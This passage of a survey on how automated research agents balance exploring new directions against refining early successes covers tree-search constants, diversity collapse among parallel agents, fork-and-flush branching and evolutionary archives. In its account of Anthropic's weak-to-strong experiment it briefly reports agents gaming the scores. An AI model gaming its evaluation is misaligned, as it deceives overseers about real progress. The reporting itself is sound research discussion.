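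Later comparisons mostly support this. Gupta and colleagues tested 30 recipes, including UCT, and none reliably beat greedy search. Zou and colleagues tested six agents, and the one using UCT came last. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a successor designed to remove three structural bottlenecks that Toledo and colleagues had identified. On 30 of the MLE-bench competitions, it ranked on average above 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest rival. Running it for 72 hours raised the figure only to 83.1%. A team with weak operators should probably improve them before putting much effort into the selection formula.

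### Why the textbook constant explores too much

The standard value of $C = \sqrt{2}$ gives UCB1's exploration bonus. This bonus outweighs the observed scores on short runs, and research agents usually have only tens or hundreds of attempts. Even when a parent has had 100 visits and a child ten, the bonus is 0.96, almost the whole range of scores between 0 and 1.

Fang and Wang argue that this is one of three faults in standard MCTS when budgets are small. The others are that it has to fill up a node with children before going deeper, and that it branches from bad attempts as readily as from good ones. ExTS addresses all three with the stretched scores, the virtual child and the limits on branching. They compared it with existing methods at equal numbers of evaluations:

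| Task | Best alternative (%) | ExTS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts for multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 58.6 | 64.9 |
| Writing prompts for checking facts (HoVeR) | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 18.1 | 19.1 |
| Identifying molecules from spectra (K-MSE) | 89.8 | 91.0 |
| Designing workflows for reading comprehension (DROP) | 89.3 | 91.0 |

The main reported result for ExTS is an average relative gain of 5.5%, but on two of the tasks the gain is measured against a method that was not the strongest alternative. Against the best alternative on each task, the average gain is about 4%, and more than half of it comes from HotpotQA.

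Fang and Wang also test whether tuning $C$ would have been enough. Standard MCTS solved between 44.3% and 45.6% of all 182 programming problems as they varied $C$ from 1 to 2, while ExTS solved 46.2%. They conclude that the shape of the search matters more than the constant. But that range excludes small values of $C$, which are the obvious fix if the bonus is too large.

Another of their results suggests that the bonus matters a great deal on some tasks. Replacing only the PUCT bonus in ExTS with UCT and $C = \sqrt{2}$ lowered its HotpotQA score from 64.9% to 58.4%, about the same as the best alternative. The same change raised its HoVeR score from 50.5% to 51.3%. On HoVeR, new results often changed the range used for rescaling, which reshuffled the early rankings, so it was safer to keep exploring longer.

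The measured trees don't fully match the argument either. If standard methods waste their budget on breadth, ExTS should build deeper trees, but on the 92 molecules where searching helped, its branches had an average depth of 3.7, against 4.4 for the existing method. Both methods found their best answer about one step from the starting guess, so with only 16 attempts per molecule there was little to gain from depth.

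Song, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested small exploration constants in *AOT*. Their system plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to ingredients that a chemist can buy. A language model proposes routes, and a UCB formula determines which partial route to extend. They ran 100 rounds of search on each of 100 difficult molecules.

| Exploration constant | Solved, all 100 molecules | Solved, hardest quarter |
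|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 72% |
| 1.41 | 80% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 68% |
| 5.0 | 76% | 52% |

A constant of 0.5 did best, although in the hardest quarter it beat 0.2 by only one molecule out of 25. Large constants did little harm on easy molecules, where even $C = 5$ solved 96% of the simplest quarter. They did the most harm on hard molecules, which needed routes of about seven steps on average, roughly twice as many as the simplest. A search that keeps switching between routes is less likely to finish a long one. Song and colleagues suggest that a language model's proposals already vary enough to make aggressive exploration unnecessary.

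Their 0.5 is not a safe default for other projects, because the right constant depends on the scale of the scores. If the example with A and B used percentages, with averages of 62 and 50, the constant would have to exceed 24 instead of 0.24 for the search to choose B. The textbook constant, which made the search explore too much before, would then make it almost perfectly greedy. AIRA and MARS avoid this by rescaling scores so that the worst in the tree becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. This makes the search sensitive to outliers. If every attempt scores between 0.60 and 0.64, rescaling spreads the scores over the full range, but one broken run that scores zero squeezes all the others into the top 6%.

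*Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn, 2025) compared 12 ways of setting UCT's exploration constant on 28 games and planning problems. Making the constant proportional to the standard deviation of the average scores in the tree worked best. The best single setting, twice the standard deviation, performed 40% better on average than the best fixed constant. Tuning both methods separately for each problem shrank the advantage to 4%, so most of the benefit comes from not having to know the scale of the scores in advance.

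These were games and planning problems with between 100 and 2,500 rounds of search. A research tree with 20 attempts gives a much rougher estimate of the standard deviation, but the rule is still easy to apply. In the example, the search would go to B if the standard deviation across the tree were above 0.12, and to A otherwise.

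## Parallel agents that converge on the same ideas

Bandits, portfolios and tree search help decide which direction gets the next attempt, but they can only choose among directions that have already been proposed. Running more agents in parallel may add few new ones, because the agents are usually copies of one model and often read each other's results. A large team can therefore end up working on only two or three directions.

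### Why extra agents can add little

Copies of a model try overlapping ideas even if they never communicate. Suppose a problem has eleven families of methods, and each copy starts with one favourite family 70% of the time and with each of the other ten 3% of the time. Nine copies that choose separately will cover 3.4 families on average, and each of the less popular families has a 24% chance of being tried. Doubling the number of copies to 18 raises the average to only 5.2. Nine copies instructed to start with different families would cover nine.

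Discussion between agents can narrow the range of ideas further. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss a research topic and then write a proposal, with 50 separate discussions for each of 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different proposals would be as varied as the real set. The score per agent was 1.03 in groups of three and 0.47 in groups of seven, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

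In this experiment, teams of agents playing experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 4.65, while teams playing early-career researchers scored 8.08. Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute this to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, because senior roles produced more variety than junior ones when all the agents talked as equals.

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) reports the opposite for roles, finding that more varied personas made the ideas more diverse. Larger groups also increased diversity, and here the two studies differ mainly on how much each extra agent adds.

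### Anthropic's nine agents

The best-known example of convergence in automated research comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the open AI alignment problem of how to train a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

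The weak teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat replies was better. The agents' job was to find a training method that got the most out of the student without access to the correct answers. Their score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

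The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. With a teacher accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Within five days, the team reached a PGR of 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. (The researchers also caught agents gaming the scores and had mixed results when they tried the winning methods elsewhere, so the 0.97 describes performance on this one test.)

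Each agent on that team started with a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, gives two examples: one agent's prompt recommended interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's recommended reweighting the training data. Beyond that, the agents chose their own ideas and experiments.

A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions. They soon settled on similar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic puts that score at almost triple the baseline from human tuning, or a little under 0.69. The team with assigned directions reached 0.97 with the same model and the same number of agents.

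### Measuring the collapse

To follow how widely the agents were searching, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, including self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, ensembles and a catch-all "other". At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's current ideas,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$. Entropy is zero when all the agents are in one family and rises as they spread out. Raising 2 to the power $H$ converts it into an equivalent number of equally popular families.

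| Where the nine agents are | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent families |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 | 3 |
| Seven in one family, one in each of two others | 0.99 | 2 |
| All in one family | 0 | 1 |

In the third case, two agents are still doing something different, but the team is spread only about as widely as one split evenly between two families.

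The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training. The directed team avoided this and searched more widely. That breadth may well have mattered, because the methods Wen and colleagues describe differ a lot in approach and score. One combined a probe of the student's internal representations with an evolutionary search and scored 0.93. Another trained first on the examples the teacher was most confident about and scored 0.68. The researchers had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

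The comparison involved only one team of each kind, and agents that read each other's findings don't produce independent results, so some of the difference could be luck. The vague directions may also have helped partly because they were good suggestions, regardless of their variety. A third team in which all nine agents received the same suggestion would have helped separate the effect of variety from the effect of good suggestions.

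Preparing a list of specific ideas in advance worked much worse than assigning vague directions. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of ideas, but these were heavily concentrated in a few directions, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance without removing it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice. With a fixed list, compute was committed to these ideas, whereas an agent would have moved it elsewhere after the first bad results. These were informal observations, which the researchers did not confirm at full scale.

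### When different starting points wear off

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up, included the missing comparison. Teams of five agents tried to train unwanted behaviours out of small models. One of these behaviours was complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and for it the researchers compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. The first kind received no human idea, the second received one idea shared by all five agents, and the third received a different idea for each agent.

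The different ideas widened the search at first. Entropy over eight families of methods started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for the teams with a shared idea, which is equivalent to 3.7 equally used families against 2.8. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. Entropy is 0.44 bits when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family and one belongs to another. The different ideas did not improve the final score. The teams without any human idea finished highest, though the difference was within the margin of error.

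This test is more careful because it has seven runs of each kind, but it doesn't show that the first result was a fluke. The five agents had instructions to implement specific proposals and then improve them, whereas the nine had only a vague suggestion. The five also shared a literature survey, and jailbreaks are well studied, so the agents may have had good reason to agree.

Convergence is premature only if a team settles on a direction before giving better ones a fair test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found very strong convergence on other problems too. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But on two problems, including jailbreaks, the agents switched from one kind of training to another once the second worked better, which looks more like ordinary exploitation than getting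 stuck. Across all ten problems, scores kept rising while diversity stayed flat or fell slightly. Progress evidently doesn't require a widening search, although a wider one might have found something better.

### AI ideas compared with human papers

Agents' ideas also cluster well beyond alignment research. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 research ideas from five agent systems and five language models in 12 fields of science. For each idea, the agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and was asked to propose something new. Four of the five systems could also search for more papers.

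Tang and Yang measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and it is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction. They made two comparisons:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two items in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
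| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers and about 21% closer to the starting papers. Mathematics was the only field where the AI ideas were not less spread out, but they still stayed closer to the starting papers. Across all fields, 90.4% of the ideas used a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a new research question. An agent like this can therefore produce many different attempts while opening few new directions.

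Embeddings are useful for showing that thousands of proposals contain similar ideas, which no person could check by reading them, but not for judging whether the ideas missing from the proposals were worth exploring. A sound experiment and a useless one can differ by a small change in wording and have nearly identical embeddings, while unusual vocabulary can place a familiar idea far from similar ones. Tang and Yang reduced differences of style by having a model extract the research question and method from every text before comparing them. Their second comparison probably still exaggerates the gap, because a later human paper counted if it cited just one of the five starting papers, whereas the agents were given all five.

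The four open models that accounted for 99% of the runs were also small by current standards, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 had only 2,400 runs, but its breadth was 0.518, the lowest of the five, so there is no evidence here that using a larger model solves the problem.

Reasoning effort and prompting can substantially change how varied stronger models' ideas are. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* covers more than 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the average distance between ideas on the same topic by 13–36%. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, achieved at least as much variety at low effort with 80–100% fewer reasoning tokens. Nobody ran the experiments those ideas proposed,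 so whether more variety would lead to better research is unclear.

### Whether variety improves results

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested the link between variety and results in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* They first examined 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions, across six language models. For each run, they recorded which type of machine-learning model the agent planned to train in each of its initial ideas, up to the first five. Agents with more varied plans won more medals (correlation 0.57). But stronger language models also tended to produce more varied plans, so the correlation alone can't show that variety led to more medals.

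They therefore ran a controlled test on 22 of the competitions, using one language model, DeepSeek R1, and ten runs per competition. The normal agents had prompts that encouraged variety, while the others had instructions to make each idea similar to the previous ones. A normal agent's first five ideas used at most two types of model in 40% of the competitions. With the instructions to keep ideas similar, that share rose to 70%.

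| Search method | Medal rate, normal prompts | Medal rate, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |

About half of the drop came from just two competitions that involved converting written text into the words a person would say aloud. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to train a language model called T5, and their runs kept timing out. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Variety helped here largely by compensating for the agents' coding limits, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that benefit to shrink as agents get better at writing code.

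The experiment also made agents less varied than usual, so it doesn't show that extra variety would help. Zou and colleagues found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance.

### What the remedies cost

Assigning each agent a starting direction is the cheapest remedy to try. Someone has to know the field well enough to write the directions, and some will turn out badly. The bigger problem is that agents drift back to the same ideas. A team could require each agent to stay with its direction for a minimum time, but that uses up budget. A 20-hour minimum for each of the nine agents in Anthropic's study would have committed 180 of the 800 agent-hours, or about $4,000.

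Using different language models has a small measured benefit, though it sounds like a more lasting solution because their habits should differ. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes only about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. Chen, Tong and colleagues found that the way agents communicated had much the same effects in teams that mixed three models. If one model is clearly the best researcher, mixing also means giving part of the budget to weaker ones.

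Reducing sharing between agents can worsen their results. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the shared forum from a team working on sycophancy, the team achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%, although they ran each version only once. Wen and colleagues tested three ways of sharing and got the best results from the most open, which copied every finding into each agent's workspace. Keyword search and a remote search tool worked less well because they mostly returned findings that an agent already had reason to search for.

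Isolating agents doesn't guarantee variety either. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that asking GPT-4o for only one product idea per session sharply reduced the diversity of the ideas. This is likely because a model without the earlier ideas in its context keeps giving its most probable answer.

Having agents share their ideas later may be a better compromise. In Chen, Tong and colleagues' experiments, the groups that started with the most varied ideas were those whose agents wrote ideas down separately before any discussion. Splitting a group into smaller ones increased variety later and kept the agents criticising each other's ideas for longer. The drawback is that agents duplicate some work before they see each other's results.

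A team can also keep its forum and tell agents to use it differently. In the MLE-bench experiment, both kinds of agent could see descriptions of earlier ideas, but one was told to depart from them and the other to imitate them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a stricter version in which an agent could train a model only if a judge found its proposed method surprising enough. The best score rose on sycophancy and stayed about the same on power seeking. In a separate behavioural audit, however, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Each rejected proposal used one round of the agent's thinking but no training time, so the filter is most practical when experiments are expensive compared with tokens.

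## Single runs that stay near an early success

Parallel agents often converge because they are copies of one model. An agent working alone can also get stuck, because each attempt starts from the code and notes of earlier attempts. The first idea that works can therefore shape hundreds of later attempts.

### One agent over ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours designing an image classifier. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time. As in autoresearch, it kept a change only if it beat the best result so far, and otherwise reverted it. The network had to compare the features of an image without directly comparing positions within it. This unusual restriction kept the agent from copying a standard design.

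The first stage used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Accuracy started at 69.7%, and the first experiment raised it to 91.1% by adding a common type of layer that the network lacked. That was about 80% of the stage's total gain.

| Experiments | Changes accepted | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 92.5% |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 94.1% |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 95.1% |
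| 43–67, after the researchers intervened | 8 of 21 | 96.6% |

(The agent did not run every number in the last row.)

Keeping the new layer was sensible, since removing it later lowered performance by 1.07 percentage points. The problem was that the agent kept making the same kind of change. Nearly all of experiments 14 to 42 adjusted settings, and together these experiments improved performance by one point. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers, told it that it could change the code, and required it to relate its ideas to earlier work. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. Because the researchers introduced these three measures together, nobody can tell which of them helped most.

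The agent also kept other early choices too long. When it moved to a larger network and 100 image classes, it carried over training settings that had worked with ten classes. Three of these settings made results worse, and the agent retuned them only after the researchers told it to. Reversing two of them gained 0.77 and 0.30 points.

In the final stage, the agent found an improvement of 0.26 points and spent the next five experiments on variations of it, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a "fundamentally different" approach, but then proposed another small variation. It never returned to a discarded branch during the ten weeks.

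Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the keep-or-revert rule, which leaves the agent with only one version to build on. They also blame the agent, because it proposed only safe changes for several experiments after each bold change failed. Because there was only one run and no comparison under another rule, this division of blame is an informed guess.

Shorter runs show some of the same repetition. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of 100 steps each, from four systems that use language models to improve programs. About 30% of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. The most common edit was to tune a number, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. The best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, so most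 of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to it.

### Eight runs on the same problem

A run that stops improving may have reached the limit of what is possible. Ruling this out requires running the same agent again to see whether it does better. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, Microsoft Research, October 2026) reports eight such runs on a programming contest problem. Their best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the weaker runs stayed behind even after considerable further spending.

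The team then mapped the programs each run had submitted, placing similar programs close together. A language model first described what each program did, so that coding style would not affect the comparison. It then judged, for many sets of three programs, which ones took the most similar approach. The map agreed with 85% of the judgments the team had held back for testing, compared with 56% for a rule that treats programs from the same run as more alike.

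Each of the eight runs mostly stayed in one region of the map, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. Between them, the runs settled in five basins. The software regularly replaced the agent's long conversation with a summary, but shortening the history was not enough to make an agent try something else. The pattern was much weaker on a scheduling task, where runs moved freely between two overlapping regions.

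### Fork-and-flush

The paper is named after its remedy, which combines forking and flushing. Forking splits a run into several branches, and flushing clears the conversation but keeps the files. An agent that starts after a flush can read the existing code but not the reasoning that led to it.

1. Start four agents from nothing and give each about 6% of the budget.
2. Keep the one with the highest score and let it work alone until the run has used 33% of the budget.
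3. Copy its files to four new agents with empty conversations, and again give each about 6%.
4. Continue with the best of the four and drop the others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 when the run has used 66% of the budget.

The three rounds of branching use about 72% of the budget, including the 54% of the budget that goes to branches the method later drops. The surviving line of work gets only 46% of the compute a single run would have had. In return, the method can choose among four alternatives three times.

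Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks, including packing shapes, tracing groundwater pollution to its source and designing a very small image classifier. They ran fork-and-flush five times on nearly every task and rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run scored 0 and the best scored 1. They also tested forking and flushing separately on the 11 tasks that needed less compute.

| Method | Average on 13 tasks | Average on 11 tasks |
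|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four runs, each with a quarter of the budget | 0.54 | not reported |
| Flushing only | not tested | 0.55 |
| Forking only | not tested | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Flushing alone added 0.10 to the single-run score, forking alone added 0.12, and the two together added 0.26. The combined gain is probably larger than the sum of the two because flushing makes the branches more varied and forking lets the method discard the bad ones. On one contest problem, a single run averaged 23.7, flushing 23.0, forking 24.6 and the combination 57.5. On another, flushing alone did better than the combination, averaging 160.8 compared with 129.7.

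The map shows how a fresh start can help. In one run on the shape-packing task, three of the four branches in a late round stayed close to where they began. The fourth jumped 43 times the usual distance between successive programs and landed in a different basin. The run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. When the map was drawn a second way, the jump was ten times the usual distance, still more than twice the largest step in any single run. Other runs improved without any branch leaving its basin, so escaping a basin is only part of the benefit.

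Telling agents to try a new approach did not make them more likely to win. In each later round, two of the four agents were told to pick a different approach and accept worse results for a while. Those agents won 46% of 178 rounds, compared with 50% expected by chance. The test measured only which branch won, so the instruction may have changed what the agents tried without improving their results.

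The team first planned to branch whenever a run stopped improving. But 15 of 25 early runs never met that condition before the budget ran out, partly because tiny gains kept resetting the timer. A fixed schedule avoids this problem. The team chose its schedule using six of the 13 tasks, which could have inflated the results, but the average gain over a single run was about as large on the six cheaper tasks outside that group.

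The budgets equalized only token spending, at roughly $60 to $1,000 per run. Most of the elapsed time went to programs that the agents wrote and ran, which the budgets didn't count. A team that spends mainly on GPU time can't assume it would see the same advantage.

### When branching is worth the cost

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking task with 200 separate puzzles, where single runs solved 155.3 on average, fork-and-flush 144.6 and the best of four short runs 141.1. Flushing alone and forking alone also did worse than a single run. Single runs probably did better because progress on this task adds up. An uninterrupted agent can solve one group of puzzles after another, but when a branch is dropped, its solutions are lost.

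Branching also gains little if all the branches do about equally well, because the best of four is then hardly better than an average one.

To find out when runs differ most, Cai and colleagues used logic puzzles and adjusted their difficulty by changing the number of variables from 10 to 100,000. They gave the puzzles to three open models and measured how much each run closed the gap between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. Repeated runs gave nearly the same result when the puzzle was very easy or hopelessly hard. They differed most when the model closed about half the gap.

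This suggests running a few short copies before committing to a branching schedule, to see how much their scores differ. The check takes fairly little compute. The puzzle experiment measured only the spread in scores, though, which does not prove that the runs were following different ideas. Cai and colleagues expect stronger models to show just as much variation, because people will give them harder problems.

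### Separate populations

Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of solutions by copying and altering the better ones. Their designers have worked on premature convergence for decades. One remedy is to divide the population into islands that develop separately, so that a solution that does well early can't take over the whole population.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searched for programs to solve mathematical problems. FunSearch divided its programs into separate groups called islands. For each prompt, it picked an island at random and showed the language model two programs from it. The model wrote a new program, which joined the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch wiped the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted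 each with the best program from a surviving island.

An island protects a weaker line of work until the next reset. With ten islands, each receives a tenth of the attempts, so half of all attempts between resets go to islands that are about to be wiped. That is wasteful if one line is already clearly better, or if a good line needs more than four hours to produce good results. The protection also weakens over time. After the first reset, all ten islands descend from at most five of the originals, and later resets can lower that number but not raise it.

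FunSearch still needed repeated runs even though it used islands. One of its best-known results was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before. Only four of 140 runs found it. At that rate, a team would need 24 runs for an even chance of finding it at least once.

### Archives that keep the best of each kind

An archive can protect unusual solutions without separating them into islands. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a method in which the user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. For programs, the features might be length and running time. Each cell holds the best solution found whose features fall within that cell's range.

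On each attempt, the algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of its solution and scores the result. The new solution goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution. A slow, short program therefore never has to beat a fast, long one. An altered copy of the short program can also land in a different cell and improve on the solution there.

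On a short run, this protection leaves few attempts to build on the best solution. If all 25 cells of a five-by-five grid are occupied, only 4% of attempts start from the best solution. With a budget of 100 attempts, each cell gets about four.

The archive wastes that budget if the features have little to do with how the solutions work. If the feature is code length, for example, two versions of the same algorithm can occupy different cells while two very different algorithms compete for one. Some cells may also be impossible to fill. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) points out that an archive that stores only the best solutions has no record of failed attempts, so the search may keep returning to a region where many have already failed.

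In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), DeepMind introduced a successor to FunSearch that drew on both islands and MAP-Elites. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), DeepMind gave few details of how it combined the two. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, gives each island its own grid and normally keeps a new program on its parent's island. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses a similar design to invent search-engine formulas, with grids based on code length and on how much a program's text differs from the others. It copies the top programs to neighbouring islands at regular intervals.

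Combining protections also increases the number of attempts a run needs. Five islands with 25 cells each have 125 cells to fill, which is more than the number of attempts many research agents get. This may be one reason full OpenEvolve recipes did so badly in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues.

### Competition among solutions of similar age

A new idea often loses to an old one only because the old one has had more work. *ALPS* (Hornby, 2006) divides the population of solutions into layers by age to make the comparison fairer. A randomly generated solution starts at age zero. A solution made by altering or combining others takes the age of its oldest parent plus one, so a small change to an old design doesn't count as new.

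Solutions compete only within their age layer. When a solution gets too old for its layer, it moves up if it beats the worst solution in the next one. Every 20 generations, the algorithm replaces the whole bottom layer with new random solutions. Competing within layers is like comparing a week-old research direction with others of the same age before testing it against one that has had three months of tuning.

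Hornby tested the method on designing an antenna for a NASA spacecraft. After 100,000 evaluations it was no better than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. After 10 million, it was far ahead:

| Method | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary evolutionary algorithm | 153.1 |
| Layers based on score instead of age | 148.0 |
| Best of 100 separate runs of 100,000 evaluations | 47.6 |
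| Layers based on age | 28.7 |

The method in the second row also kept adding new random solutions, but they made little difference because older solutions at the top of each layer kept them from moving up. Regularly adding new solutions helped only when they had time to develop before competing with the best ones.

With ten layers of equal size, the bottom layer always takes a tenth of the budget, and the other young layers use additional compute. The antenna results suggest that this use of compute is worthwhile only on very long runs. A research agent with a few hundred attempts might never run long enough to benefit, although its attempts are much better informed than random changes to an antenna. The new ideas must also differ from existing ones. If a language model keeps drafting the same idea, the youngest layer only protects a copy of what the older layers already contain.

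### Restarts

The simplest protection is to restart from scratch, so that nothing the last run settled on carries over to the next. In the earlier example, where a search takes one hour half the time and 100 hours otherwise, restarting after each unsuccessful hour cuts the average wait from 50.5 hours to two.

That calculation requires knowing when to give up. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a schedule that works without knowing that. Its runs have lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, then the whole sequence repeats, followed by a run of 8, and so on. Most runs are short, but long ones occur often enough to complete a search that needs more time. They proved that the schedule's average wait is at most that of the best fixed cutoff multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that wait. With one hour as the unit, the schedule takes about 2.2 hours in the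 example.

The proof covers searches that can recognise success. An agent trying to get the highest score usually can't tell whether it has finished or is stuck, so it doesn't know when to stop restarting. Restarts are also wasteful when every run has to repeat the same groundwork. If an agent needs 20 attempts to get a working baseline, one run of 100 attempts leaves 80 for improving it, while four runs of 25 leave a total of 20. Fork-and-flush avoids this repetition in its later rounds because the new agents inherit the files and restart only the conversation.

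## Setting the exploring share and revising it during a run

Most of the methods described so far require someone to decide how much to explore. Epsilon-greedy needs a value for $\varepsilon$, UCT needs an exploration constant, and fork-and-flush follows a fixed timetable. No single setting suits every project. When Gupta and colleagues made a search modify a random earlier program 20% of the time, scores rose on one problem and stayed the same on another. The best share also changes during a run, as the remaining budget shrinks and evidence accumulates.

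### What should raise or lower the share

| Circumstance | Effect on the exploring share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More budget left | Higher | More attempts can use what a trial reveals |
| More untested directions | Higher | One of them is more likely to beat the current leader |
| Noisier scores | Higher in a long run, lower in a short one | Telling directions apart takes more attempts, which a short run can't afford |
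| More expensive trials | Lower | The same budget leaves fewer attempts that could use the information |
| Small changes help more often | Lower | Each exploratory attempt gives up a likelier improvement |

The first row describes the exploring share at one moment. Over a whole run, a larger budget can lead to a smaller share, as it does under explore-then-commit.

Noisier scores can raise or lower the exploring share. For two directions whose average scores differ by 0.5, the explore-then-commit formula raises the exploring share of a 1,000-attempt run from 13% to 35% when the standard deviation of the scores doubles from 1 to 2. In a 50-attempt run, the same doubling cuts the share from 76% to almost nothing, because 50 attempts are too few to show which direction is better.

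Extra directions raise the exploring share only while the team has enough attempts left to test them. With 20 attempts left, it makes little difference whether there are 40 untested ideas or 400.

The last row is probably the easiest to check during a run. In Karpathy's two-day run, one experiment in 35 helped, so using an experiment for exploration meant forgoing about a 3% chance of a small gain. If one small change in three helps, that chance is about 33%.

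### Exploring early and concentrating later

The simplest budget-based schedules are instructions in a prompt. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a multi-agent research system whose planning agent explores freely while more than 20 experiments remain. With 10 to 20 left, it focuses on promising directions, and with 5 to 10 left, it makes only refinements it has high confidence in. With fewer than 5 left, it needs strong evidence that an experiment will beat the current best.

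*The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) reserves about the last 30% of rounds for refining the best result or stopping. If nothing has beaten the baseline by then, the agent instead keeps exploring to the end, since it has nothing worth refining.

These rules respond differently to run length. AlphaLab's agent explores freely for the first half of a 40-experiment run but for 90% of a 200-experiment run. The 30% reserve leaves 70% for exploration in both, and explore-then-commit explores for a smaller share of the longer run. The difference matters less if the agent keeps inventing directions worth testing. If it has only a fixed list of directions, 180 experiments of free exploration are probably far too many.

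*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) divides each batch of ideas between new ones and variations on ideas that have already beaten the baseline, and changes the split from round to round on a schedule. In a batch of 50, for example, raising the share of variations from 50% to 80% would cut the new ideas from 25 to 10.

### PrimeScientist's rule

Yu and colleagues built the most explicit version of this schedule into PrimeScientist. They treat research as a series of decisions, and before decision $t$ the agent's situation is

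$$X_t = (x, \mathcal{P}_t, \mathcal{H}_t, B - U_t),$$

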